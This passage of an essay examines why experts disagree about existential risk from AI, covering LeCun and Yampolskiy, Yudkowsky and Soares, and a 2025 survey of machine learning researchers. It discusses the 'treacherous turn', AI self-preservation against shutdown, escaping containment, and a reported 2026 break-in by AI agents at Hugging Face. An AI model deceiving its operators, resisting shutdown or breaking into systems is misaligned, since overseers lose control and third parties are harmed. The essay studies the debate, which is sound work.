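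One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligent machine permanently. The revised version finds seven conflicts between them and traces these to three basic ones. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards along the way, while Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves and escape any guarantee of safety. LeCun also thinks good AIs could be used against rogue ones. Finally, he thinks people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but Yampolskiy answers that this history is no guide when the first failure may leave no chance to try again.

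Truong and colleagues call these specific, researchable questions, which seems right about the first two. The third is about which past cases resemble this one, and the forecasters could not settle that kind of question even though they were considering the same history.

The study also can't show that deep disagreements are rare, because its method has no separate category for them. Truong and colleagues counted disagreements about whether something was valid evidence as disagreements about values, along with moral ones. They acknowledge this and suggest that disputes about evidence deserve their own analysis. The results depend on the procedure in other ways too. The first version compared other parts of the same two interviews and found a single root, whether anyone can control advanced AI at all.

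### What the experts' disagreement is evidence of

Disagreement among experts matters if we have to rely on their judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, discusses the split among experts. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, and more than 300 AI scientists signed a public warning in 2023. LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, take the opposite view.

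The page interprets this as a sign that the field is immature, since experts in a mature field do not normally disagree so much about how a machine works. Immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them. The page compares them to imaginary physicists who could "grow" bombs without knowing how they worked, and who kept making bigger ones while two-thirds of the most honoured scientists begged them to stop.

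The argument for immaturity is plausible, but the comparison assumes the danger. Everyone knows that bigger explosions do more damage, but LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether more intelligent machines are also more dangerous. The "two-thirds" also refers to only three people, the winners of a Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are worried, and LeCun is not.

The page concludes that the lack of consensus is "not evidence that things are fine". This is true if it means that the disagreement doesn't show AI to be safe. But the page treats nuclear scientists' agreement about the danger of nuclear war as informative. If LeCun had joined the other two, Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably have counted that as further evidence of danger, so his dissent must be at least slight evidence against it. The field's immaturity also makes confident forecasts harder to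 justify, and Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast is among the most confident.

Andreessen's complaint that such arguments are unfalsifiable predates the book but applies to it. According to the Cosmos Institute, Yudkowsky has written about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong goals behaves well while people can still correct it. If an AI misbehaves, that seems to support the theory, but if it behaves well, it may only be waiting. A critic can fairly say that if bad behaviour makes the theory more likely, good behaviour must make it less likely.

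A defender can answer that the book's main claim is falsifiable, since it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and we survived. But nobody can run this test safely. So critics would be more accurate to say that the theory offers no safe early test, and fairer to ask whether its parts can be tested separately.

Some of them probably can. The book treats an AI's abilities and goals as independent, so making it more intelligent doesn't make it kinder. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute thinks this is misleading about the systems companies are building. To predict what people will write about right and wrong, a model has to learn what they praise and condemn, and he thinks it absorbs some human values as it does so. The institute says that early experiments by his colleague Matt Mandel support this. Yudkowsky could reply that a model sufficiently capable of deception would pass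 any such experiment, whatever its values.

That reply is reasonable for a model that can deceive its testers but much weaker for one that can't. In Truong and colleagues' reconstruction, Yudkowsky says that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security. By his own account, then, good behaviour before that moment should be some evidence of safety. If he and his critics agreed in advance how to recognise the moment, experiments done before it could count against either side.

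### Who calls whom arrogant

The clearest charge of arrogance against people worried about AI risk appears in the Cosmos Institute's guide. It describes the view of Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen. They think that predicting how AI will develop over the next few years is essentially impossible and that arguing oneself into a doom scenario, often a very specific one, is "a form of epistemic arrogance". The phrase is the institute's description of their view, not a quotation from either man. Ball and Cowen would rather let society encounter the technology, respond to particular harms, and adapt through courts, standards bodies and experiments by individual states.

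The charge has some force against detailed stories, because every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but it has less force against a general warning. It also applies to the alternative of waiting and adapting, which relies on a forecast that the first serious harm will be small enough to learn from. Ball and Cowen also point out that laws are hard to repeal once the predictions behind them prove wrong. This is a good reason to write laws carefully, but it does not make anyone arrogant. On Tanesini's account, an arrogant person claims an exemption from giving reasons, and people who conclude that AI will lead to doom have usually given many reasons for thinking so.

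Yudkowsky and Soares's website makes a complaint in the other direction, that some eminent scientists "wave the concerns aside without articulating much in the way of counterargument". Its imagined example is a scientist who answers a warning with "That sounds ridiculous!" The complaint is unfair to LeCun, whom the same page calls "outspokenly dismissive", because he did give reasons. In the pair of arguments described above, Truong and colleagues extracted fifteen premises from LeCun and eight from Yampolskiy, though some of LeCun's fifteen may be false.

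The complaint fits better when a sceptic has only a sentence or two. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Her reason was that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. This is also a prediction about a machine nobody has built, so by Andreessen's standard it is no better than the claim she rejects. But a short answer to a journalist is poor evidence of anyone's character. Swoboda and colleagues point out that criticism of the idea of existential risk appears mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and seldom in academic papers. Readers therefore tend to see the sceptics' conclusions without much of their reasoning.

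Some people on the concerned side have called the sceptics deniers. Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%, titled a 2021 paper *AI Risk Denialism*. The word suggests someone who rejects an established fact, as climate change deniers do. Yudkowsky and Soares admit on their own website that there is no such consensus about AI, so the label treats an open dispute as settled. Despite its title, the paper sorted the sceptics' objections into types, such as technical objections and objections about priorities, and a later survey used this scheme. In 2023 Yampolskiy and a co-author used the milder phrase "AI risk skepticism".

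*Nature* and Price were both harsh. The editorial wrote of "fearmongering" and compared talk of existential risk to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues. It also said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has similarly questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. People who warn of these dangers may have such motives, but their warnings could still be correct. By contrasting existential risks with "actual risks", the editorial also assumed that existential risks are not real, although whether they are real is the question it wanted people to stop discussing.

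Price called this dismissiveness "little short of reckless" when the bar for taking such a risk seriously should be so low. He also wrote that *Nature* could not possibly have had the expertise to take a side. That is too strong, since he acknowledges that the editors had spoken to academics who shared their view and that major figures support each side. But he criticised an institution to avoid attacking individuals, stated two objections to his own rule, and did not claim to know whether AI will be dangerous. He was asking *Nature* to justify its position in the way he had tried to justify his own.

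### What many AI researchers haven't heard of

Before concluding that experts disagree because their principles clash, we should check whether they know each other's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten responded. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that Field also held.

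Participants rated how well they knew eight technical ideas, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, which Field assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Two of the passages were warnings about AI, one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was an older essay by Bill Joy, mainly about the dangers of other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction.

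The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field concludes that some disagreements about safety come from different ideas of what AI is.

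This sounds like what Smith and Lynch call a framework-level disagreement, in which people mean different things by the same words, but the clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. On a five-point scale, safety researchers' agreement with the statement about self-preservation averaged 3.7, while academics and industry researchers each averaged 3.4, so all three groups leaned towards agreeing. They differed far more about the off switch, where safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. Many academics apparently expect AI to want to survive but are less sure that this would stop us from switching it off, which people can debate without first agreeing on what AI is.

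The survey also supports the distinction between belief and action, as when a homeowner who expects no fire still buys insurance. Of those who answered, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know basic ideas from the safety literature. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which the survey's figures contradict.) 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than we are. Even with "the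 AI alignment problem", a third knew little more than the phrase.

People who knew these ideas worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always switch an AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. Most people who can explain transubstantiation are probably Catholics or former Catholics, but this doesn't show that the doctrine is true or that others reject it out of ignorance. The same reasoning could even support the sceptics. The most concerned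 participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

Still, people cannot reject an argument on principle if they have never heard it. If most machine learning researchers have not heard the standard reason for expecting an AI to resist being switched off, some of their disagreement with safety researchers may be shallow. Hearing the argument might change their minds, or they might raise a good objection that safety researchers had missed.

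After reading the passages, participants were slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and it made little difference which passage they had read. Field sees this as a sign of robust worldviews. It could equally mean that five minutes' reading isn't enough to change people's minds, especially since a fifth of the participants had dropped out before the final part. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study is better evidence that the disagreement is deep, because its sceptics knew the other side's case well and still hardly changed their views. Missing information therefore doesn't explain their scepticism, though it may explain the views of many people who have not looked into the question.

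A few of Field's participants also explained what they disliked about the passages. One objected to extending the line on a graph, saying that anyone "with a scientific brain" knows trends cannot predict the future. Taken literally, this objection would also rule out expecting AI to remain as controllable as it has been so far. Field, quoting the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, describes a more careful version of the contrast, in which engineers tend to start from problems that existing systems already have, while people with a more philosophical approach think about the limits of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that today's systems could not act out. Ngo and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2021.

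### The evidence of 2026

Shared evidence changes minds about what AI can do. By the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters had sharply raised their estimates of AI's impact. Events change minds about its danger less easily, because each side can often fit them into what it already believed.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun and Yampolskiy had recorded their interviews well before this, but each could explain the break-in with little change to the premises that Truong and colleagues extracted from the interviews. LeCun held that engineers make a technology safe by improving it over decades, as they did with jet engines, so he could treat the break-in as a failure that people survived and can learn from. Yampolskiy held that developers keep discovering behaviour they never intended and that nobody can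 test for all of it, so he could treat the break-in as one more example and warn that a later one may leave no survivors to learn from it.

The event bears more directly on narrower claims. About a third of Field's participants had agreed that we can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly. Anyone who believes this should want to know how soon someone noticed what the agents were doing, and whether anyone could have stopped them before they did harm. Both questions can be answered without taking a view on superintelligence. The answers would be more persuasive if people had predicted how quickly operators would notice, the kind of advance prediction Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky to make.

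The same problem affects how people interpret gains in AI's abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares, as the Cosmos Institute presents them, think we are alive only because AI is still weak enough to manage, so every gain brings the danger closer. Law thinks a model that gets better at predicting human writing also takes in more of what humans value, so the same gain might make it safer. The physicist David Deutsch thinks language models are leading us away from general intelligence, because new knowledge comes from bold guesses that no amount of data contains, and these models only fill in the gaps between things people have already written.

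Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is somewhere in between. He thinks language models are a step in the right direction but that making them larger won't be enough, because predicting text does not teach them why actions have the results they do. The institute says this is why a model could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and still fail at primary-school geometry. Hassabis could accept the result that won Yudkowsky his bet and still say that something important was missing.

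Deutsch's view looks easier to test than the others, since an AI that produced a truly new explanation would refute it. The Cosmos Institute reports some evidence that AI can already generate new hypotheses, but adds that people who agree with Deutsch could say these merely extend existing lines of inquiry. They may be right, but almost any discovery extends an earlier one. Unless they say beforehand what would count as a new line of inquiry, Andreessen's complaint about untestable claims also applies to them.
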